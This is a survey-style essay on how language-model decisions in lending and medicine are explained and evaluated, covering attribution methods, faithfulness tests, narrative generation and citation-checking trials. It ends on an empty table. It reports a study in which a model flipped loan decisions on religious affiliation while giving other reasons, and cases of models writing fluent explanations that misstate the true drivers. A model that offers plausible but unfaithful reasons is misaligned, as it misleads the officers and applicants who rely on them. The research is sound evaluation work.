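# Explaining language model decisions in high-stakes use: the frameworks, how they are evaluated, and what they fail to show

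## What is being explained, and four things an explanation can be tested for

An explanation of a language model's decision is an account, in words, numbers or rules, of why the model gave one answer and not another. Language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Hospitals, lenders, insurers and public agencies use them to recommend or make high-stakes decisions, meaning those that seriously affect a person's health, money, liberty or rights. A model computes each answer using billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as reasons. Researchers and vendors have therefore built many explanation frameworks, which are methods or designs that produce, structure or present reasons for a model's decision.

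This already matters in banking. Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process* reports that the Dutch bank is expanding its use of an AI agent that reads mortgage applications and explains possible outcomes before an employee makes the final decision. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their rules. However, "AI lending" does not always mean that a language model makes the decision. Mint's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of MSME loans* (2026) reports that the State Bank of India used AI and digital data to underwrite that amount of small-business loans in fiscal year 2026, but assessed the borrowers through a business rule engine.

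*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) works through an example in which a machine-learning model refuses an applicant with a credit score of 580, a yearly income of $28,000 and existing debts of $10,000. Suppose instead that a language model receives the application, the credit report and the lender's policy, and returns the word "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons.

Several people want an explanation, for different purposes. The loan officer has to sign the refusal or overturn it, and needs to know whether the reasons hold for this file. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose that an explanation should help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change for a better result next time. An auditor looks for patterns across thousands of files and also examines the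 refusal letters, since US creditors must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. The developer looks for faults, such as reliance on an irrelevant detail that happened to correlate with bad loans in the training data. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that an inaccurate explanation would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. One explanation will rarely serve all these people. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, suggests that a developer may need attribution scores, while a patient using a diagnostic chatbot would do better with an analogy.

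### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it changed the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes thousands of altered copies of the application, each with some words or entries removed, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and keeps only a handful of features so that a person can read them. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the real model f, πₓ gives more weight to cases near the application x, and Ω penalises complexity. The formula holds only near that application. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin note that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model behaves very unevenly even there.

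*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The method starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how far each one moves the output, and averages over every possible order. Suppose the average approval score is 0.60. Revealing income alone lowers it to 0.45, revealing debts alone lowers it to 0.50, and revealing both lowers it to 0.20. Income changes the score by −0.15 when it is revealed first and by −0.30 when it is revealed after debts, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.225. The value for debts is −0.175, and the two add up to the total change of −0.40. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so working versions estimate the average from samples. Common shortcuts also treat the features as independent,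 though features such as income and credit score seldom are.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused at an income of £30,000 but would have received an offer at £45,000, with everything else the same. They favour small changes, but add that the smallest is not always the most helpful, because some things about a person cannot change. Attribution scores do not show which changes would have altered the decision. In the refused-loan example, the credit score receives a SHAP value of −0.35, income −0.25, debt −0.15 and length of employment +0.10, and the system tells the applicant that an income of around $50,000 might bring the SHAP value for income close to zero. The credit score and debt would still count against the applicant, and the reply does not state whether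 the loan would be approved at the higher income.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead searches for a short list of conditions that keeps the prediction the same. Such a rule qualifies as an anchor if the model gives the same answer for at least 95 per cent of the altered copies of the input that satisfy it. For a model trained on Lending Club data, one anchor for the prediction "bad loan" was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. An applicant with a score of 580 who received that rule would know that a higher income alone was very unlikely to change the prediction.

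These methods predate today's language models, which can also explain their answers in prose. A self-explanation is the reasons a model states for its answer, and a reasoning trace is the text it writes while working towards the answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) also covers retrieved sources, where the system fetches documents and links its answer to them, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computation inside the model. One interpretability tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

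| Kind | What it might yield for the refused applicant | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Credit score −0.35, income −0.25, debt −0.15, employment +0.10 | Many runs of the model; some faster versions use its internals |
| Counterfactual | "With an income of $45,000, the answer would have been yes" | Repeated runs of the model |
| Anchor | "Score of 649 or less: refuse, almost whatever else the file holds" | Many runs of the model |
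| Self-explanation | A paragraph that names the score and the debts | The model's text |
| Reasoning trace | The working that precedes the word "refuse" | The trace, if the vendor shows it |
| Cited sources | The clause of the lending policy and the page of the bank statement | The text and the documents |
| Reading of activations | A sign that the model registered the applicant's religion | The model's internals |

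The last column matters in practice because a lender that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see inside it. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) classes LIME, variants of SHAP and step-by-step reasoning as methods that work without access to a model's internals, and probes, attention maps and mechanistic interpretability as methods that need that access. The lender can still run attribution on a language model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does so with SHAP, and treats the models' self-explanations as unverified claims to check against the SHAP scores. SHAP is itself an approximation, so a mismatch is a reason to look further but does not show which account is wrong.

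### Four separate tests

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused the two and that this was dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but inaccurate account of how the model reached it. They argued that asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful cannot help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Language models make the problem worse because they write fluently whatever they are given. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) observes that loan officers and applicants do not read lists of attribution scores, so developers have a language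 model turn the scores into prose. The paper warns that an ungrounded credit rationale in fluent prose is more persuasive than the correct one.

Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model, such as deleting the stated reason from the file and checking whether the decision changes. However, Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use.

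An explanation can also be tested for whether it helps a person act better. The loan officer should catch more wrong refusals with it than without it, and the applicant should fare better next time. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misreport what the model had used. Conversely, a faithful explanation can fail to help. If a lender has two independent grounds for refusal and the letter names only one, the applicant can fix that one and still be refused. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes such explanations as faithful to the rules but offering no recourse, meaning a change the person can make that would turn a refusal into an approval.

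Correctness is a property of the decision, which is correct if it meets the standard set for it. For the loan, that standard might be the lender's eligibility rules, and checking the decision requires those rules and the true facts of the file. Repayment is another possible standard, but it is harder to apply because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not consider the right answer, because people need accurate explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes.

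### Faithful or unfaithful, right or wrong

Suppose the lender's rules require a credit score of at least 560 and an income of at least $30,000. The applicant, with a score of 580 and an income of $28,000, fails on income. The model rejects the application and gives income as the reason. When it is re-run with an income of $31,000, it approves the application. In this case, the explanation is faithful and the decision is right.

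Now suppose the payslip shows $38,000 and the model misread it as $28,000. The refusal is wrong, but the stated reason, an income of $28,000, is still a faithful account of what led to it. Herrera would call this explanation untruthful because it conflicts with the facts in the file. It is still useful to the applicant, because anyone who compares it with the payslip can find the error.

An unfaithful explanation can accompany a right decision. The applicant's income really is $28,000, and the model gives it as the reason for refusal, but it refused because of the applicant's postcode and would have done so at $38,000 too. A review would uphold this refusal. The fault leads to a wrong decision only when somebody from the same postcode applies with a good income. The model refuses that applicant because of the postcode but gives another unfaithful explanation, that the debts are uncomfortably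 high. This is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan, so the loan officer sees nothing to question.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested language models on pairs of synthetic loan applications that were identical except for a single attribute. In one pair, a sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model rejected one version because it considered the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and approved the other because it considered the same ratio outweighed by creditworthiness. It did not mention religion as a reason in either. No sensible lending rule could require both decisions, so at least one was wrong, yet the reasoning reads equally well in both. Each version received only one response, so chance may have affected any single pair. The average over 2,500 applications is stronger evidence. The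 model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

A faithful explanation can also cast doubt on decisions that are mostly right. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished internet posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject and would not help classify posts from elsewhere.

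### Who takes part in the test

The usual way of sorting evaluations is older than the current models. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided them by who takes part and what they do:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users on real tasks. Loan officers would decide actual files with and without explanations, and researchers would count the errors they caught. Explanations written by people provide an important baseline.
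- **Human-grounded** evaluation gives simpler tasks to people who need no expertise. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's answer, which tests its simulatability. The user study in *Anchors* was of this sort, and participants predicted the model's behaviour more precisely, and with less effort, from anchors than from linear explanations.
- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a formal measure, such as the drop in the model's confidence after they delete the words that an explanation marks as important.

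The easier methods measure less of what the loan officer and the applicant care about. Asking people to choose between two explanations measures plausibility, and a deletion score is meant to measure faithfulness, but only the trial with loan officers would show directly whether they decide better. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore wanted formal measures to rest on earlier experiments with people. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods that explain a language-processing model after training, found that researchers rarely ran trials like the one with loan officers, because they take a long time and each one fits a single application.

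Doshi-Velez and Kim also thought a system needs no explanation when its mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system in use so well that they trust its decisions. They thought explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do, and gave fairness in lending as one example.

People disagree about how far that reasoning applies, and there are five views. Many designers add an explanation to the model's answer so that a clinician or loan officer has reasons to weigh. Others link each claim to a source the reader can check. A third group wants the decision itself to come from steps or rules that people can inspect, rather than from a hidden process that needs a separate explanation. A fourth argues that the decision-maker owes the person affected reasons they can use to contest or change the outcome. A fifth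 asks first for evidence that the system decides correctly often enough for its stated use, whatever explanation comes with it.

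## The view that explanations should be added to the model's answer

Most explanation methods take a finished model and add reasons to its answers. In support of this approach, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) argues that nobody can follow the internal reasoning of a model with billions of parameters. It accepts that designers can build models that are readable from the start, but argues that such models often lose accuracy or do not scale. Hospitals, law firms and public agencies are adopting the large models anyway, so people have to oversee them, and a doctor who receives only a diagnosis has little basis for judging it.

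*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) proposes a plan for governing opaque systems in which developers remove avoidable opacity, set limits on the rest, and rely on institutions to supervise what remains. The paper treats full transparency as unattainable and calls for explanations suited to each person's role. In *LLMs for Explainable AI*, Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) write that many experts outside machine learning cannot use technical explanations, and propose that language models turn these explanations into plain narratives. Adding explanations is also practical because a lender can do it without rebuilding the model it already uses.

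### Matching the explanation to its reader

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call their framework TAXAL. It is meant for explaining the language model itself, and it sorts explanations along three dimensions. The cognitive dimension is whether people understand the explanation, the functional dimension is whether it helps them do their work, and the causal dimension is whether it is faithful to what produced the answer. A designer follows five steps:

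1. Identify the reader: a developer, a regulator, an expert such as a doctor, or an end user such as a patient.
2. Decide which dimension matters most to that reader.
3. Choose a suitable method, such as a plain-language rationale for understanding, attribution for debugging, or a counterfactual for causes.
4. Balance the three dimensions, because none is enough alone.
5. Try the explanations where people will use them, and revise.

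The most detailed example is a patient who arrives in an emergency room with chest pain. A language model reads the records and suggests a diagnosis of heart attack. The cardiologist sees the findings behind the suggestion, including raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and an abnormal heart trace, and the steps that lead from them to the diagnosis. The cardiologist also sees a counterfactual explanation, which says that a heart attack would be less likely without one of the abnormalities in the trace. The patient reads only that the test shows a pattern often linked to heart attacks and that immediate treatment is recommended. Six shorter cases cover contract review, tutoring, public benefits, hiring, mental-health screening and attempts to get round a model's safety rules.

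All of these are illustrations. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues state that the medical case is simulated, with no real doctors or patients, and they list the lack of quantitative assessment among the framework's limits. Nobody tested the cardiologist's counterfactual by changing the record and running the diagnosis again. TAXAL proposes "what if" simulations for doctors, which could supply that second run, but reports no results from one.

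The framework also grades six explanation techniques as high, medium or low on each dimension, based on the researchers' own judgement. No technique gets a low grade on any dimension. SHAP and LIME get a high grade on the causal dimension, but according to an appendix to the same paper, they are often unfaithful when applied to large, non-linear models. Language models are large and non-linear, so a hospital that used the grades to choose SHAP for its auditors would be choosing it for a property it may lack.

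Giving each reader a different explanation can keep information from the person with the most reason to look for bias. In the hiring case, recruiters and auditors see how the system ranked the candidates, while a rejected applicant gets a simple, respectful explanation that keeps the model's internals private. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge that a full causal account might reveal bias and that clear reasons for rejection might create legal liability. The employer therefore has a motive to withhold the fuller account from the applicant.

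They also cite a study by Wang and Ding, which found that people who were less able at the task trusted the system more when it gave any explanation, whereas more able people responded to the quality of the reasoning. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt explanations to the reader. But the finding also suggests that the people who most need a simplified explanation may trust it just because it is there.

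### Expert review before deployment

Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025) built and ran a system for small-business lending, described in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*. Here too, the explanations are of the language model's decisions. The model reads a firm's financial report and answers "fund" or "reject". They trained five models on 4,800 reports averaging 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and kept three more sets of 1,200 for validation and for three rounds of improvement before deployment.

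In each round, the framework first measures how uncertain the model is about each report. It uses entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible outputs, and perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text low probability. Experts then review a sample weighted towards the uncertain cases. They agree or disagree with each decision and grade its explanation as poor, moderate, good or excellent. The explanation is a heat map of the report, with words that favour funding in green and words that favour rejection in red. The word scores come from SHAP, LIME or a third attribution method, integrated gradients.

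Developers also check whether the explanation is stable by rewording the report without changing its meaning and comparing each word's score before and after. The reviewed samples then go into the next round of training, and the rounds continue until agreement, stability and uncertainty all meet set thresholds. After deployment, the system accepts the model's confident answers and sends the uncertain ones to an expert.

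Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, did best after three rounds. Its precision was 0.812, so roughly one in five of its positive predictions was wrong according to the dataset's labels. The predictions of BERT-large, the smallest model, had a correlation of −0.543 with the right answers. Guessing would give a correlation of about zero, so one this negative suggests a fault in the experiment more than a weak model.

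Three experts assessed the explanations on 70 samples over the three rounds. Sachan and colleagues report that the experts agreed most about SHAP, and they treat this as a sign that its explanations are stable and understandable. Their measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, is κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ)/(1 − Aₑ), where Aₒ is how often the raters agreed and Aₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa does not measure how good the explanations are, so three experts who all rated the same half poor and the other half moderate would produce a perfect score of 1.

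As printed, the formula for the stability check averages the differences between the word scores before and after rewording, adds the raters' agreement, and requires the total to exceed a threshold. Larger differences would then help an explanation pass, which is presumably the opposite of what Sachan and colleagues intended. They report no separate result for the rewording test, so it is hard to know how stable any of the explanations were.

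Even a correct stability test would show only that an explanation stays the same. If a model refuses people because of their postcode, an explanation that names the postcode every time is stable and faithful, but the refusals can still be wrong.

Routing uncertain cases comes closer to checking the decisions. For Llama 3, Sachan and colleagues would accept answers with entropy below 0.164 and perplexity below 47.824. They do not report how often the accepted answers were wrong. It is also unclear how many answers would qualify, because they give Llama 3's mean entropy as 1.1. That is far above the cut-off and above the maximum of 1 that they state for the measure.

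The last part of the framework is an audit log. For each case, the system saves a file with the prompt, the model's response, the explanation, the expert's identity and the expert's final decision. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and stores it on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily rewrite. An auditor later recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. Sachan and colleagues altered between 2 and 18 per cent of the stored files and timed the audit on two blockchain networks. The audit took longer when more files had been altered. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the system saved it, but the file still contains any mistakes the model made, such as misreading a payslip.

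### Turning attribution scores into prose

Other frameworks use the language model only to write the explanation. A conventional model makes the decision, SHAP or LIME scores the inputs, and the language model turns the scores into prose. The appeal is that prose is easier to read than raw scores. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system of this kind, reports a score of 0.793 out of 1 for how well its narratives helped readers make sense of a prediction, against 0.270 for the raw SHAP output. The factors mentioned in the narratives also accounted for 94 per cent of the SHAP weight. However, a narrative can mention all the important factors and still be wrong about whether they raised or lowered the prediction.

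Simonae, Marcon and Casanova, in *Bridging AI and Ethics*, built a two-layer system for retail credit in Brazil, where people can request a review of automated decisions. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, makes the decisions, and an OpenAI model writes the explanations and advice. They trained and tested the XGBoost model on a public dataset of 10,476 applications. Three rules were meant to keep the prose accurate. The language model receives only computed figures and may not infer others, it receives a feature only if removing that feature worsens the credit model's performance, and it may highlight a factor only if SHAP and LIME both show the factor's effect in the same direction.

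XGBoost classified every test case correctly, as did four of the other six models that Simonae, Marcon and Casanova tried. They acknowledge that this may be overfitting, meaning that a model has learned quirks of its dataset. They still consider the setting useful because a model that makes no errors lets them study errors in the explanations separately. When they masked the five features that SHAP ranked highest, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 1.0 to 0.0. Masking LIME's top five had the same effect, so they concluded that the explanations were faithful.

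The masking test supports less than that. SHAP and LIME had picked the same five features in a different order, so masking those features could not show which method was better. An F1 of zero can also mean that masking made the model give everyone the same answer. In an earlier test in the same paper, removing XGBoost's most important features lowered its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks applicants, by only 0.011. Most importantly, the masking test checks the attribution scores across the whole dataset, but not the explanation that any one applicant receives or any of the prose.

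For the prose, Simonae and colleagues ran ten invented applicants through the system and printed the results. They describe the explanations as clear and practical, and they acknowledge that no loan officers or applicants tested them. Several of the printed explanations contain errors:

| Applicant (all rejected) | In the file | Output of SHAP or LIME | Prose for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
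| 1 | Salary of R$5,400 | Salary listed as a key negative factor | Salary helped according to SHAP and hurt according to LIME |
| 2 | Employed, 24 months in the job | Time in job counted against the applicant | "Extended unemployment" had a major negative impact |
| 5 | 120 months in the job | LIME's rule for rejection includes more than 75 months in the job | Reduce time in the job to below 75 months |
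| 6 | 30 months in the job | Time in job counted against the applicant | 30 months is slightly below the ideal range of 22 to 75 |

The language model seems to have introduced the errors for applicants 2 and 6. It treated months in a job as months without one, and it placed 30 below a range that starts at 22. Under the third guardrail, applicant 1's explanation should have left out salary, because SHAP and LIME point in opposite directions in the explanation itself. Applicant 5's advice follows the LIME rule accurately, but the rule is at fault. Nobody can shorten the time they have already spent in a job, and the system counted more than 75 months as a strength when it approved applicant 7. Better prose would not have helped applicant 5, because the language model had no way to detect that the underlying score was a poor guide.

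*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* examines a 2026 lending system of the same design, whose developers did check the prose against the scores. They trained the credit model on 26,064 loan applications, averaged the SHAP and LIME scores, and passed the top four factors to phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the case they audited, an applicant earning $92,000 a year wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94 per cent chance of default. The size of the loan had by far the largest score, but phi-2's explanation omitted it. The explanation instead attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate. Because the developers had set phi-2 to give the same output every time, this explanation would have passed any test of repeatability.

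The scores behind the written explanations were also unreliable. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but did not reliably agree on the order. Across 100 applicants, the score for income had its more common direction only 53 per cent of the time. Some of this variation is legitimate, since the same income can count in favour of a small loan and against a large one, but it makes the direction easy to get wrong. Past defaults ranked sixteenth of seventeen features because the lender's own loan grade already reflected them. A refusal letter based on the scores would omit past defaults, and could describe the model accurately while misleading the applicant about what went wrong with the application.

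One audited case cannot show how often such errors happen, and phi-2 is much weaker than the models a lender could use today. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested narratives from several language models on four datasets, covering credit, employment, student performance and law. More expensive models wrote more accurate narratives. Many errors came from facts that sound bad but that SHAP had scored as favourable, such as having no checking account. GPT-4o mini ranked the checking account first regardless of its SHAP rank. The facts behind these errors are more common in some social groups than in others, so the errors were too. The paper found 19 disparities between groups, none in narratives by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

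Stronger models are also very good at copying what they receive. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models a ranked list of features for each of 500 loans and asked them to return it. They did this for two credit models, for a total of 3,000 outputs. The only error was in a feature's name, where a model wrote "2 Months" instead of "2 Years". The task was easier than writing an explanation because the models didn't have to write prose or state the direction of each feature's effect.

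When Geng and colleagues withheld the ranking and asked language models for the four most important features, the answers overlapped with SHAP's top four for XGBoost by only 10 to 23 per cent on average. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give about 17 per cent. Two worked examples raised the best result to 38 per cent. They conclude that lenders should use language models to present attribution scores, not to replace them.

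Developers can also check the prose before anyone reads it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a second language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for correction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* proposes similarly checking whether each factor in the prose was in the prompt, whether its direction is right, and whether the largest factor appears. If a narrative fails, the lender would send a fixed template instead. These checks would have caught phi-2's errors but would have passed the advice to applicant 5, which matched its score.

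### The reply that these are process controls

Supporters can answer that these frameworks were not meant to prove a decision correct. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues want explanations that people can justify and contest, but do not expect full transparency. Simonae and colleagues want their narratives to accompany expert review and deeper audits. Sachan and colleagues want a record of who decided what, partly to protect experts from unfair blame when a decision goes wrong. On this view, the frameworks are process controls, like a rule that two people must sign a large payment, which is useful even though two people can still sign a bad one.

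The reply works well for the audit log. If a lender refuses someone after misreading a payslip, a record that nobody can alter lets a reviewer find the mistake months later and see who approved it. The reply is weaker for the explanations, because the papers sometimes claim more for them. Simonae and colleagues say the fall in F1 confirms that the explanations are "mathematically faithful to the model", and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues write that their invented cases validate TAXAL's capacity to guide design.

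A process control also needs evidence that it catches faults. Sachan and colleagues could have counted the wrong decisions that passed their uncertainty thresholds, and Simonae and colleagues could have counted the narratives that contradicted the file. TAXAL would need a working system before anyone could count its faults. Trials with users would be needed to show whether loan officers and doctors notice the faults that remain, and none of the three frameworks has been tested in one.

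## The view that each claim should be tied to a source

If each claim in a model's answer links to a source the reviewer can read, the reviewer can check the answer without knowing how the model computed it. That source might be a clinical guideline or the patient's record for a doctor, the statute for a benefits officer, or the payslip for a loan officer. Citations are appealing because, unlike attribution scores, they point to evidence outside the model. A loan officer can open the linked payslip and spot a misread income in seconds.

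This view requires each claim to have support, meaning that the source attached to the claim backs it. Researchers also call this grounding. Support is different from faithfulness, because the model that refused an applicant over their postcode could still have cited the income rule and the payslip accurately. On this view, the hidden reason matters less than whether the stated grounds are true. Support is also different from correctness, and that difference is a bigger problem for the view.

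Most systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and the language model answers with those passages in its input. The model can still add claims that the passages do not contain, or combine two passages wrongly, so some developers also check the finished answer.

### Checking an answer one claim at a time

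Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built such a checker for questions about cancer treatment. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that someone can verify by itself. Their example is that trastuzumab, a cancer drug, is indicated for breast cancer that is HER2-positive, meaning that the tumour makes too much of a protein called HER2. The method has five steps:

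1. The model answers the question using passages retrieved from clinical guidelines.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, the system retrieves the seven most similar guideline passages, and the model marks the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites each false fact and checks it again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

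OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out all five steps in the main tests, so the same model wrote the answers and judged them. The checker also accepts the question as a source, because otherwise it would mark a patient's age or tumour size as false when no guideline mentions that patient. As a result, it cannot detect when the question misstates the patient's record.

Medically trained reviewers then judged the verdicts and the rewritten answers on four sets of questions:

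| Question set | False facts caught | "False" verdicts that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, also used to choose the prompts | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a tumour board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The checker rarely raised false alarms, but it missed about half of the false facts outside the set used to choose the prompts. It helped most with the tumour-board cases, where specialists meet to plan a patient's treatment and no guideline passage contains a ready answer. In a 2025 preprint, Vladika and colleagues had reported a 40 per cent improvement on those cases. One medically trained scientist, working under supervision, judged the tumour-board answers, whereas four physicians working independently judged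 the 60 test questions.

The published paper's abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80 per cent, but that figure is for MedGemma 27B on the prostate cancer questions used to choose the prompts. With GPT-4o, the rates on the first three sets were 50, 38 and 25 per cent. Hallucinations made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the facts in those sets, so each rate is based on only a few cases.

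Other measures showed smaller gains or none. When GPT-4.1 scored GPT-4o's answers to the prostate questions, correctness was 66 out of 100 both before and after checking. On a benchmark of guideline adherence, checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer raised it to 28.3. Self-criticism gives the reviewer no sources, though, and providing them is half the checker's purpose. Even the best method for linking a fact to its guideline passage ranked the right passage first 75 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who opened only the first link would see the wrong passage a quarter of the time. The right passage was in the top three 91.9 per cent of the time.

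A verdict of true or false can also be too crude. Whether a drug "works", for example, depends on the dose, the patient and what the person asking hopes it will do. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decide less, communicate more* that medical claims are often underspecified and that labelling them true or false is inherently subjective. They would treat fact-checking as a conversation in which the checker can find out what the person means.

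### Two trials with doctors

The largest test of how clinicians respond to checked claims is a randomised trial in cancer care by Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), *Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust*. It collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians, an average of 21 each. Atomic fact-checking raised the share of ratings that expressed trust from 26.9 to 66.5 per cent. Average trust rose by almost one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.94). Other ways of making the model's advice more transparent had effects between 0.25 and 0.50. Vladika and colleagues describe the trial as a practical application of their algorithm, and Lisa Adams, the trial's first author, also co-wrote their paper.

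Clinicians evidently value claims they can check. But these figures do not separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so they cannot show whether trust in the wrong ones fell. Suppose that 90 of 100 recommendations are right and 10 are wrong. Clinicians could reach 66.5 per cent trust overall by trusting about 74 per cent of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, which would be excellent. They could also reach it by trusting both kinds equally, and trust in the wrong ones would then have risen from about three in ten to almost seven in ten.

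The second possibility is a real concern because the checker misses many false facts, and the reader then sees a false claim with a guideline link and a verdict of "true". More trust in wrong advice can do harm. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which physicians who received flawed ChatGPT suggestions did worse than those who received error-free ones.

A smaller trial did measure whether the recommendations were right. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), Carl, Hetz and colleagues compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot for urologists. UroBot retrieves guideline passages, cites them within the answer, and previews the source text. An earlier version, described in *Superhuman performance on urology board questions using an explainable language model*, retrieved ten passages for each question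 and instructed the model to answer from them.

Thirty urologists worked through ten rounds of cases on urological cancers, judging recommendations from UroBot and ChatGPT. They assessed whether each recommendation was correct, whether it was properly attributed to a source, and whether they could verify that source. UroBot scored 73 per cent for correctness against ChatGPT's 50, 74 against 30 for attribution, and 84 against 35 for verifiability. After each round, the urologists also said which system they preferred for accuracy, verifiability and trust, and they consistently preferred UroBot. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28 per cent were out of date or did not exist, and 83 per cent did not point to a specific section.

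This is better evidence than a trust rating alone, although it covers only ten cases and relies on the urologists' own judgement of what was correct. It also doesn't isolate the effect of showing sources. UroBot received guideline passages before it answered, which may have improved its recommendations whether or not the urologists saw its sources. If the percentages all count the same assessments, in at least 11 per cent of them the urologists could verify UroBot's sources but did not consider its recommendation correct.

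### How often citations support the claim

A citation can fail because the document doesn't exist, is about something else, or supports only part of the sentence. *MedCite* (2025) measures citation recall, which is whether a statement's citations together support everything in it, and citation precision, which is lower when some of them don't help check it. A sentence with one citation that fully supports it and one that is irrelevant would have full recall but poor precision.

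Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited page supported 56.7 per cent of the cited statements they could check. Of all statements, 20.8 per cent were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages did. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6 per cent) than for low-risk ones (6.4 per cent).

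An automated classifier made these judgements and agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In most of the disagreements, the humans found support that the classifier had missed. The estimate of 56.7 per cent already corrects for such errors.

Researchers find more support when they give the model good documents and ask for exact quotes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 questions written from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Software checked that the quote was in the source, and a language model then judged whether the quote supported the whole claim. The table shows five of the models, with every figure a percentage of that model's claims:

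| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quote supports at least part | Quote supports all of it | All of it, after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
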